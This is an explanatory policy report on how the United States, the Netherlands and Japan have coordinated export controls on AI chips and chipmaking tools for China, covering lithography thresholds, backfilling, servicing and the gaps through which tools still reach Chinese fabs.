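# Allied coordination on export controls for AI chips and chipmaking tools

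## Chipmaking tools, export controls and the case for acting together

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software, technical knowledge and services may go abroad, to whom and for what use. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to stop China from buying the most capable chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that would let it make such chips at home. US officials argue that China uses advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. But some of the most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments write their own export rules and whose companies have large customers in China.

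Allied coordination means getting the Dutch, Japanese and other governments to restrict the same exports as the United States. Advocates argue that American controls can hurt China's chip industry immediately even if the United States acts alone, but that the effect will fade unless other countries join. Judging that claim requires knowing how chips are made and what each kind of control can restrict.

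### What a fab needs, and who sells it

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Some tools deposit a film of material on the wafer. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern on it with light, etching tools cut the pattern into the film, and other machines clean the wafer and measure the result before the next layer begins. An advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. A new fab costs $10–20 billion, and tools make up 70 to 80 per cent of that. A fab that lacks one indispensable kind of tool cannot make up for it with more of another. A country can therefore hold a chokepoint (a product that China needs, cannot yet make itself and can buy from only a few countries) without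 leading the industry as a whole.

*Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023), by Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes which countries lead in different types of chipmaking tools. American companies are the exclusive or dominant suppliers in several categories, including deposition, etching and process control (the inspection and measurement of wafers). In 2019, the Netherlands and Japan together held more than 99 per cent of the world market for steppers and scanners, the lithography machines that project the pattern onto the wafer. Japan also dominates the tools that process resist, the wafer's light-sensitive coating. The three countries account for nearly 90 per cent of global tool sales, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National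 Security*. The six largest toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron and Advantest in Japan.

Two kinds of lithography matter most. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a very short wavelength, about 13.5 nanometres, so they can print the finest patterns in a single exposure. Only ASML sells them, at up to nearly $400 million each, and the Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019. Immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) machines, which ASML and Japan's Nikon sell, are one generation older. They use 193-nanometre light and a layer of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. A fab can print finer patterns than these machines normally allow by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multiple patterning, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. The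 American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that China's several hundred DUV machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026, which China's Huawei would package into AI chips.

### Kinds of control

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on chips and tools. Most of these controls are licence requirements, which differ in what triggers them. The table follows the distinctions that Allen and Isaac Goldston draw in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025).

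| Kind of control | What triggers the licence requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List-based | The product is on a control list, whoever buys it | The US list entry of 2022 for 11 types of advanced chipmaking tool |
| End-user | The buyer is on a list of named organisations | Huawei, which is on the US Entity List |
| End-use | The seller knows of a restricted purpose | An otherwise unrestricted tool for a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips |
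| Countrywide | The goods are going to a particular country | High-end AI chips for any buyer operating in China |

These overlap in practice, since a list entry can apply to only one country. A countrywide control may also cover only a country's domestic firms and exempt foreign-owned ones. The *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have US officials press allied governments for "countrywide controls" on chipmaking tools.

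Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on how officials treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, they normally refuse them. Controls can also cover servicing, meaning the maintenance, spare parts, software updates and engineering support that a tool needs after its sale.

Every kind of control has its own gaps that allow leakage, in which restricted capability reaches restricted users. An end-user control fails if a listed company buys through an unlisted affiliate, which IAPS describes Huawei doing on a large scale. An end-use control depends on what a seller can find out about what happens inside a Chinese fab. Countrywide controls leave fewer gaps, but sellers lose more trade.

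### The rules of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its new policy in a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), and set out the legal text in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The computing half of the policy requires a licence to export to China chips above a performance threshold and computers that contain them, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It also restricts goods for Chinese supercomputers.

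The other half deals with manufacturing, and draws its line at the kind of chip that a fab makes:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer with non-planar transistors;
- DRAM, or working memory, at 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, or storage memory, with 128 layers or more.

Chinese-owned fabs beyond any of these thresholds face a presumption of denial, while BIS decides case by case on fabs in China owned by multinational companies. The rules also require a licence for components that would help China build its own tools. They restrict "US persons", including both citizens and companies, from supporting advanced production in China even when no American product is involved.

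SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, shows how the list-based and end-use controls work together. Allen and Benson distinguish 11 types of tool used only for advanced production from a much larger "node-agnostic" group, which fabs use for both old and new chips. SMIC's 14-nanometre plants can expect to be refused both groups, while its 28-nanometre plants may still buy the node-agnostic tools. Washington therefore let Chinese companies make older chips with American tools only at plants that did not make advanced chips, which meant it had to know which plants those were.

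Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (CSIS, 2022) describes the package as using four American chokepoints at once: AI chip designs, chip design software, chipmaking tools and the parts inside those tools. It also calls the package "fundamentally unilateral". The Commerce Department said that it had briefed and consulted close allies, but none of them had adopted matching rules. BIS also labelled the new control on AI chips unilateral, and undertook to replace it if an international export control regime adopted an equivalent. That was unlikely, because the regime that covers such goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus among more than forty members, including Russia.

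### Why the rules reached foreign chips but few foreign tools

A country's export rules ordinarily stop at its border, but the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US licensing to some goods made abroad. It applies if the goods, or the essential equipment in the plant that made them, are the direct product of certain US technology or software. BIS used the rule in 2020 against foreign firms making chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2022, BIS wrote new versions for advanced computing and for supercomputers.

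The rule works for AI chips because both their design and their manufacture rely on American technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks a fab in Taiwan to make it. The designers have almost certainly used American software, and the fab certainly uses American machines. Either link is enough to bring the finished chip under US rules once the fab knows it is going to China. A fab that goes ahead regardless risks losing access to American tools, without which it could not operate. All high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States, according to *United States Announces Export Controls*. Most of the chips China wanted were American designs anyway. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* puts the US-designed share of AI chips in Chinese data centres at more than 90 per cent.

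Swanson (2023) reported in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* that the October measures on foreign-made goods "applied only to chips, not the machinery used to make them". That is slightly too strong, because BIS also extended the rule to many kinds of foreign goods bound for 28 organisations on the Entity List. But those were mainly chip designers and supercomputing centres, and the rule did not cover a Dutch scanner shipped to an ordinary Chinese fab. Within two weeks, ASML (2022) told investors that the restrictions "do not amend the rules governing lithography equipment" that it shipped from the Netherlands. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, explained in Bloomberg's *ASML Sees ‘Fairly Limited’ Impact From Latest US Curbs on China* (2022) that ASML was a European company with limited US technology in its products. The restriction on US persons did affect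 ASML, which told its American staff to stop servicing customers in China. The company expected indirect effects on about 5 per cent of its order backlog.

Washington could therefore restrict chip production worldwide through its own toolmakers, but it had no comparable power over foreign toolmakers. In 2022 it chose to ask the allied governments to pass their own restrictions. It did not write a direct product rule for tools until December 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

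American companies had already shifted much of their China-bound shipping to plants abroad. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), Allen compared the three largest US toolmakers' equipment sales in China with US exports of such equipment to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024, which means that by then most of the machines were shipping from other countries. Industry sources told him that much of the shift began as a legal way around controls that applied only to shipments from US soil.

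### The argument, premise by premise

The case for acting together rests on five steps.

1. China needs foreign tools to make advanced chips in quantity.
2. The United States does not supply all of those tools.
3. Allied firms could replace many of the tools that it does supply.
4. China cannot soon replace them itself.
5. Therefore US controls weaken with time unless the allies adopt matching ones.

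The first two are the best supported. Allen and Benson found American equipment in nearly every Chinese fab, and IAPS reports that China still relies on stockpiled imports for complex steps such as lithography. IAPS expects China's output of AI chips in 2026 to reach only 1 to 2 per cent of what US companies produce. AEI's figure of millions of dies is compatible with this forecast because it estimates what the installed machines could print. Both AEI and IAPS treat foreign lithography as the deciding factor in China's progress.

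The fourth premise had strong support when the allies were deciding. China's best lithography company, SMEE, had only a prototype of a machine one class below immersion DUV, and Allen and Benson judged it more than 15 years behind the Dutch and Japanese. ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to bring EUV to market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that catching up would be hard but does not think it impossible for a country with China's resources. It names five things that would speed China up: imported components, subsidies, copied designs, experienced engineers returning from abroad, and fabs willing to test unfinished Chinese machines. Allied governments have some say over the components and the know-how, so their cooperation could matter even if no Dutch or Japanese company ever sold China a complete tool. How far Chinese suppliers have come since then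 is disputed.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which has the least evidence behind it. Allen and Benson wrote that China alone would probably have taken decades to replace the equipment that the United States had stopped selling, but that with assistance from the Netherlands or Japan it might have been "back up and running in as little as a year or two". They do not show how they arrived at either figure. The lower one is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the same paper, where they write that the 11 controlled types of tool have no foreign substitute and that a rival product line would cost Dutch or Japanese firms billions or even tens of billions of dollars to develop. A year or two seems believable for a company that already makes something close to the American machine and has to adapt it, but very optimistic for a tool that nobody outside the United States has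 ever built. The argument can still hold if the delay is much longer. If allied firms needed six or seven years and China on its own needed twenty, the allies would still decide how long the controls last.

US officials accepted from the start that they would need other countries to join the controls. One told Reuters in 2022, as quoted by CSIS, that the unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Park (2026) makes the same point about the current round of controls in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, and adds South Korea, which makes memory chips, to the countries that Washington needs.

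*The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, presents a trade-off for the United States between acting alone at once and spending more time to get allies on board. Allen and Benson give two reasons why the United States went first. Chinese companies were buying tools as fast as they could in expectation of controls, and Washington wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs that it refused to bear itself. They still call going first a gamble.

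### Backfilling

The third premise depends on backfilling, in which foreign suppliers take the sales that US firms are no longer allowed to make. Dutch or Japanese companies may do this simply because a market that used to be unattractive has become attractive, whether or not they want China's chip industry to succeed.

An example with invented figures illustrates the calculation. Chinese fabs spend $1 billion a year on one advanced etching tool, and American firms supply nearly all of it. A Japanese company could develop a rival for $1.5 billion. It would earn a 40 per cent margin on sales and expects to sell the tool for ten years.

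| Invented figures | US firms compete in China | US firms must leave |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese firm's share of the market | 10% | 50% |
| Sales per year | $100 million | $500 million |
| Margin per year | $40 million | $200 million |
| Margin over ten years | $400 million | $2,000 million |
| Development cost | $1,500 million | $1,500 million |
| Result | loss of $1,100 million | profit of $500 million |

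The tool and the company are the same in both columns. The project breaks even at a market share of 37.5 per cent. The firm has no hope of reaching that share while competing with the American incumbents, but can expect to exceed it once they have left the market.

Suppose the Japanese government is considering its own control, which would take effect after the firm had spent the development money but before it had sold anything. The firm's expected margin is then $2,000 million multiplied by the chance that no such control arrives, and it will not start if it puts the risk of a control above 25 per cent. A credible promise of a control from Tokyo can therefore prevent backfilling well before any Japanese law changes. Doubts about whether Washington will keep its controls also deter the firm. If American firms returned after four years and cut its market share back to a tenth, its ten-year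 margin would be $1,040 million and it would lose money.

The sales that foreign rivals could take were smaller than China's total spending on tools, since US firms could still sell to fabs that made older chips, but they were large enough to worry the US firms. Swanson reports that American companies said Dutch and Japanese rivals might rush into the market the Americans had left. The trade lawyer Clete Willems told a House committee in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese firms had themselves suggested the US rule would help their business in China, according to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*. Allen and Benson add that, in the longer term, a company that had paid for its new product line with Chinese sales could compete with the Americans everywhere else.

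In *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Kevin Wolf (2023), who ran US export administration under President Obama, calls a control effective if it denies the goods to the users of concern, and counterproductive if it harms US industry to the benefit of competitors in allied countries. By these definitions, backfilling would make a control both ineffective and counterproductive, because if a Japanese firm fills the order, the Chinese fab still gets its tool and the American company loses a customer.

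### Two different requests

Allen and Benson infer from this that the United States wanted two things from the Netherlands and Japan. The first was a promise not to backfill sales of the tools in which American firms lead. The second was a halt to sales of advanced lithography tools, which American firms do not sell. Sources with knowledge of the talks confirmed to them that the January 2023 understanding covered both. The Dutch and Japanese governments turned that understanding into national rules later that year.

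The two requests impose different costs on the allies. A company that agrees not to backfill gives up business that it mostly does not yet have. A company that stops selling immersion scanners to China gives up existing orders for a product it spent years developing, and no American competitor makes a matching sacrifice. But the promise not to backfill directly protects the market position of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which invites suspicion that Washington is looking after its own industry. Wolf, aware of this, advised Congress to make clear that the policy was not "part of a mercantilistic plan".

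The lithography request would be enough by itself if China had no advanced scanners, because a fab missing one indispensable tool cannot make the chip. China has no EUV machines, but it does have the immersion machines it bought while it could. For a fab that already owns those, the next shortage may well be in etching, deposition or inspection tools, where the American controls apply and where substitutes from allied countries would most undermine them.

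## What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to control, and what they left out

The Netherlands began restricting China's access to lithography before the American rules of October 2022. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly persuaded the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China, partly by showing it classified intelligence, according to a 2025 CSIS study by Allen and Goldston. In an October 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The ministry also noted "an emphatic appeal" from the United States.

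The Dutch government needed no new law to refuse ASML a licence. EUV scanners were already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, so ASML needed a licence to export them, and each member of the arrangement decides for itself whether to grant one. Immersion DUV machines were not on the list, so restricting them required new rules.

### The understanding of January 2023

On 27 January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the United States to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking tools, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023). The three governments did not publish the terms. The briefing cites press reports that the two allies feared Chinese retaliation and, for similar reasons, would each draft their own measures instead of adopting the American ones. Some officials told Allen and Benson that "understanding"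 was a better word than "deal" because details were still open.

Part of the agreement may never become public. Allen and Benson point out that the Dutch government could move from judging licence applications case by case to a presumption of denial without announcing the change. The published rules therefore show which exports need a licence, but not how many applications the government approves.

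The allies could not easily have acted through Wassenaar, where any member can block a change and Russia had made clear that it would. Members usually add to the list only once a year, and Allen and Goldston estimate that a new entry can take up to three years even in good conditions. The founding document also states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which rules out a control aimed at China. The European Union's own list mostly followed Wassenaar's.

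Both countries had to rely on national law. The Dutch used Article 9 of the EU regulation on dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), which lets a member state ban or require a licence for exports of goods not on the EU list, for reasons of public security or human rights. Allen and Benson had expected them to use Article 4, which concerns weapons of mass destruction. Article 9 is broader, so the Dutch government did not have to link every lithography scanner to a nuclear or missile programme. Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which allows controls on exports that would obstruct international peace and security.

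### The first two lists

Japan announced its list of 23 types of tool on 31 March 2023 and brought it into force in July. Hideki Tomoshige notes in CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* that the list covered immersion lithography, which Japan had not previously controlled. The economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that Japan did "not have one particular country in mind", but the licensing rules differ by destination. Exporters can ship to the United States, the Netherlands or Taiwan under a general licence. Exports to China require either a narrower licence, tied to specific goods and an established trading partner, or individual approval.

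The Dutch order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), appeared on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. It covers immersion scanners above a threshold, three kinds of equipment for depositing or growing layers on the wafer, and the protective films for EUV masks, as well as specially designed parts, software and technical knowledge. The controls on scanners meet Washington's request on lithography, and those on deposition tools seem to fulfil the promise not to backfill. The government expected only 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that.

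The scanner threshold shows how much can depend on one number in a technical note. The Dutch order covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, which is also the Wassenaar limit. Neither text measures what a machine achieves in a real fab. Both use a formula:

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K is a constant that the rule-makers choose. An ASML immersion scanner uses 193-nanometre light and has a numerical aperture of 1.35. Wassenaar sets K at 0.35, which gives 50 nanometres and leaves the machine uncontrolled. The Dutch set K at 0.25, which gives 36 nanometres and brings it under control. Older "dry" DUV scanners have a numerical aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nanometres even with the Dutch value of K, so the licence requirement still does not cover them.

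The Dutch control also depended on overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed. Multiple patterning requires good overlay because the exposures have to fit together. In 2023 the Dutch controlled only immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better, which left out ASML's slightly less accurate 1970i and 1980i.

### Additions from 2024

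The Dutch closed that gap on 7 September 2024, when an amending order, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), extended the overlay range to 2.40 nanometres. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stresses that officials would assess each application and that "this is not an export ban".

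The change restricted less new trade than it might seem, because US rules already blocked sales of the two models to Chinese customers, as Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* points out. ASML said it would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for export licences. The news site Domino Theory warns that ASML has a motive to play down the effect of controls. It also reports that the Dutch government later confirmed that licences were also required for the machines' spare parts and software updates, which the American rules had not fully covered.

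The next extension took effect on 1 April 2025. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added:

- inspection systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, and precise tools for measuring overlay;
- more deposition equipment, and some cleaning equipment;
- software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks;
- upgrades that raise a controlled scanner's output by at least 1 per cent.

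The last item matters because a faster scanner recovers some of the production lost to multiple patterning. Van Gerven (2025), in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list*, notes that leading-edge fabs look for defects below 10 nanometres, so the 21-nanometre threshold also covers inspection tools far less advanced than the best. The Dutch measure followed an American update of 2 December 2024. ASML expected no effect on its business, according to Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*.

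Japan also expanded its controls. In September 2024 it added scanning electron microscopes, which fabs use for inspection, and technology for gate-all-around transistors, which succeed the design used in 16-nanometre chips. In January 2025 it proposed 21 more items, including advanced chipmaking tools. The following month President Trump and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba promised further talks on aligning export controls.

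In the most recent Dutch change, the best immersion scanners moved from Dutch to European control on 15 November 2025, after the European Commission added many of the Dutch items to the EU list in September. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) keeps the 1970i and 1980i class, the inspection tools and most of the deposition tools on the national list. National authorities still decide on licence applications, but every member state must now require a licence for the best scanners. The move also shields the Dutch government from some criticism, because people with complaints about the list can now take them to Brussels, as a politician remarks in Bits&Chips' *EU centralizes export controls easing pressure on Dutch tech firms*.

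### The three systems compared

The Netherlands and Japan have added products to their control lists, bringing them closer to the US list. The table compares the other parts of the three countries' export control systems. It draws mainly on Allen and Goldston, whose account runs to March 2025, and on Tomoshige for Japanese law.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed products | Yes, and entries can apply to China alone | EU list plus national additions, for all destinations outside the EU | International lists plus national additions, with stricter licences for some destinations |
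| Named users | Entity List, including Chinese chip companies | None, short of EU sanctions | A list limited to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| End uses | Includes advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, cyber surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Services | US persons may not support advanced Chinese fabs without a licence | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction |
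| Reach abroad | Re-exports and many foreign-made goods | No equivalent | No control on re-exports |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced fabs | Case by case, with EUV blocked for China | No presumption of denial, according to a 2023 press report |

The lack of controls on users and end uses matters mainly for products that are not on a control list. Dutch exporters of listed products have to name the end user in their licence application, so officials can block the sale of a scanner to SMIC even if SMIC is not on any list. But suppose SMIC wants an ordinary cleaning tool, of a type that no country lists, for a plant that makes 14-nanometre chips. An American company would probably be refused a licence to supply it, while a Japanese company could ship a similar tool without seeking permission.

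### Wolf's three gaps

In testimony to the Senate in February 2023, before either ally had published its rules, Kevin Wolf predicted that the agreement would leave out controls on Dutch and Japanese citizens who help advanced Chinese fabs, on named companies like those on the Entity List, and on supplying China's own toolmakers. Dutch and Japanese companies would therefore still be able to sell goods and services that their American competitors could not.

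None of the three had fully closed by the time Allen and Goldston wrote.

- **Citizens.** The Dutch order covers the technical knowledge needed to use or build a listed tool, which restricts some of what an engineer may pass on. It does not stop a Dutch engineer from helping a Chinese fab with unlisted equipment. Japan's law does not apply to Japanese citizens who live abroad and work on chip projects there, and Tomoshige writes that covering them would take an amendment to the act.
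- **Named companies.** Japan added 42 organisations to its end-user list in January 2025 and planned a second list for military users. But no ally had publicly put Chinese AI or chip companies under end-user controls as the United States has.
- **Chinese toolmakers.** The Dutch control on specially designed parts keeps some components from companies such as SMEE. Neither ally had a rule that applied to an ordinary component because the buyer would build chipmaking tools with it.

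The Dutch order of November 2025 does not change this, since it only moves and restates product entries. The allies have closed several gaps in their product lists since 2023, but the gaps Wolf described concerned the kinds of control.

### Two tests of partial alignment

China's imports of chipmaking tools rose sharply in the months before the allied rules took effect. A *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data found that they reached $5 billion in June and July 2023, up 72 per cent from $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022, and that most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. Allen and Goldston read this as a massive stockpiling effort, which was possible because the rules were announced in March but not enforced until July and September.

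The timing fits that reading, although the figures cover all tools, not only those about to need a licence. Chinese companies were also building fabs for older chips, and some of the deliveries would have happened anyway. Still, a buyer with four to six months' notice of a restriction has an obvious reason to order early, and a scanner that arrived in August 2023 can print chips for many years. The Dutch extension of September 2024 took effect the day after its publication, which left no time to order early, but Chinese fabs had already bought many of the machines.

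Firms may be able to avoid a control that stops at the border by moving production abroad, as a quite different case suggests. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals, which chipmakers need. A 2023 World Bank analysis, which Allen and Goldston cite, found that Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. The move was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, and it greatly weakened the control.

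Tool production is harder to move abroad than chemical production. A company that wanted to build a listed tool abroad would first need permission to export the technology, and would have to rebuild a supply chain of very specialised parts. But Tokyo would have little reason to refuse permission for a plant in a friendly country, and Japan would then have little legal control over where the finished machines went. According to Tomoshige, the trade ministry can ask exporters to report re-exports, but it cannot punish those who do not. American toolmakers' shift to foreign plants suggests that the industry can relocate when the rules reward it. The Korean case is better read as a sign that companies could evade allied controls on tools this way than as evidence that they already do.

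### Missing powers or missing will

Allied governments may have left the gaps because they lack the legal powers to do more or because they do not want to, and Allen and Goldston find some truth in both explanations. No ally has a real equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, and EU members can restrict named companies only through sanctions, which need unanimity. But the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 rested on laws already in force, so Allen and Goldston conclude that legal limits cannot fully explain the delay. They leave open whether poor American diplomacy or allied reluctance explains the rest.

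Allen and Goldston's evidence supports a sharper division than they draw: legal limits explain the missing lists of companies and the lack of reach abroad much better than they explain the other gaps. Governments could have changed the timing, lengthened the product lists and added a presumption of denial under existing powers. The 2019 EUV refusal shows how much a government can restrict through a licensing decision alone. According to a press report that Allen and Goldston cite, Germany was reluctant in March 2024 to block exports of Zeiss optical components to China, yet four months later it used its national powers to list other chipmaking equipment.

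Services are the hardest case to classify. The allies can already control services that support weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 the United States decided that helping an advanced Chinese fab "could involve 'support'" for such weapons, an interpretation that Allen and Goldston call novel. The allies' laws have similar wording, but the allies do not interpret it that way. A Dutch or Japanese court might reject the American interpretation, but no ally has tried using it.

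Governments can also change laws that limit what they can control. Japan tightened its export control laws under American pressure after US intelligence discovered in 1987 that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers. South Korea and Taiwan use laws outside their export control systems to restrict their citizens' work for China's chip industry. A lack of legal powers is therefore a good explanation for what the allies left out in early 2023, but a weaker one for gaps that remain years later.

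In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed up to Pax Silica, a US-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, while lobbying Washington against new limits on ASML (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). By November he was telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

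## How tools, parts and servicing still reach China's advanced fabs

Foreign tools, parts and engineering support reach China's advanced fabs in three ways. First, a sale may be lawful because the seller's government permits what Washington forbids. Second, a tool may be sold lawfully to a permitted buyer and then used to make chips that the rules are meant to prevent, which is called diversion. Third, people may evade the rules illegally, for example by falsifying paperwork. If allies adopted the same rules as Washington, they would stop the first kind of sale. They would do less to prevent diversion, and little to prevent evasion unless they also enforced the rules.

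### Lawful sales

The best evidence on lawful sales comes from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee obtained sales data from three American toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It added up their sales to Chinese companies that were on any of three US government lists at the time, or were known affiliates of a listed company. In 2024 the American toolmakers sold these customers $786 million of equipment, Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The American total had fallen by 56 per cent since 2022, while the combined Dutch and Japanese total had more than tripled. The committee does not allege that any of these sales were illegal, since a sale to a listed company does not always need a licence.

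These figures are weaker evidence of backfilling than they look. ASML mainly sells lithography machines, which no American company makes, so most of its $2.98 billion cannot have come at American rivals' expense. Tokyo Electron does compete with American firms, but the committee does not say which of its tools replaced theirs. Some of the growth also came from a booming Chinese market. The two firms' sales to listed companies tripled while those companies' share of the firms' China revenue rose by half, so total China revenue must have doubled. McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a House hearing in November 2025 that total China revenue grew by only 50 per cent (*Protecting the Foundation*, 2025). He seems to have confused revenue growth with the rise in the listed companies' share.

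Washington also licensed some tool sales. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker asked BIS for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned. The House Select Committee on the CCP thinks the licences were very likely not for advanced tools. It also found that Washington was slow to list companies that took over the role of those already listed. Lam's sales to listed companies fell by $900 million from 2023 to 2024, while about $2 billion of new sales went to these replacements before they were listed.

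### One scanner, two SMIC fabs

Under American rules, SMIC may install ASML's NXT:1980i, one of the older immersion scanners, at a 28-nanometre fab but not at a 14-nanometre one. The scanner has an ordinary use at a 28-nanometre fab, but with multiple patterning it can also print 7-nanometre chips. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) describes the American restriction on such machines as covering only a limited number of advanced fabs.

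Since September 2024, selling the 1980i scanner to any Chinese fab has also required a Dutch licence. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) therefore overstates China's access to older equipment by calling it "unfettered". But Dutch officials allow some Chinese firms to buy the scanner to make older chips, according to *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), Ball's testimony at the same hearing as McGuire. Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

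Whether SMIC's order is approved thus depends on which fab the scanner is for. An official can confirm that the 28-nanometre fab exists and that such fabs use immersion scanners, but cannot tell from this where the machine will be in two years or what it will print. SMIC could move it to another plant. It could also keep the scanner in the 28-nanometre fab and change what the fab makes, by exposing some layers several times and adding a few other tools. In both cases nothing crosses a border and nobody applies for a licence. ASML's engineers may notice a change when they visit, but to alert officials they would have to report on a customer.

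Nobody has published a count of diverted machines. Ball states as fact that buyers either stockpile the scanners or divert them to advanced lines, while the committee says only that China "could be diverting them". McGuire says evidence suggests that SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, publicly described as 28-nanometre projects, are working well below that, but he does not set out the evidence. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's better scanners in late 2023, Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero and orders for the 1980i nearly tripled. This is circumstantial evidence of diversion, because fabs that wanted the 1980i for advanced chips would have ordered this way, but so would fabs that were expanding production of older chips or expected the Dutch to restrict the 1980i next.

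Under a countrywide control, officials would only need to check whether a machine was going to China, which is much easier than checking what happens inside a fab. The committee and McGuire would apply such a control to every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced fabs use. Many fabs that make chips for cars and appliances use the same size, so the control would cover them too. This is partly intentional. McGuire cites a projection that China's share of the world's older chips will rise from 34 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2027, and he wants to stop that rise. Someone worried only about AI chips could settle for a countrywide ban on immersion scanners. Neither version would remove machines that China already has.

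The committee proposes routine inspections of tools that remain on sale, carried out inside fabs, and devices that report each tool's location. These measures would make a rule that applies to specific buildings easier to enforce, but only if Chinese fabs let the inspectors in.

### Evasion

Evasion is the hardest kind of leakage to measure, and accusations can go beyond the available evidence. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China. Washington has published no evidence for the claim. ASML denied ever shipping an EUV machine there, according to DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). The company said that an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so nobody could easily move or run one without its knowledge.

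### Keeping installed machines running

Immersion scanners also need regular recalibration, replacement parts and preventive maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs for this kind of work, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. CNAS writes that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance its scanners need, and quotes one expert's estimate that they need it about every six months. With this maintenance, a scanner may last up to 30 years.

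McGuire reports that American companies stopped all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs because of the US rule against US persons supporting them. Dutch and Japanese engineers who are not US persons may continue this work, because their governments lack matching controls on services or have chosen not to use their powers. McGuire says allied firms still have staff at SMIC and Huawei sites. But even without a general rule on services, the Dutch government can restrict much of ASML's service work because it requires licences for parts, software and technical knowledge.

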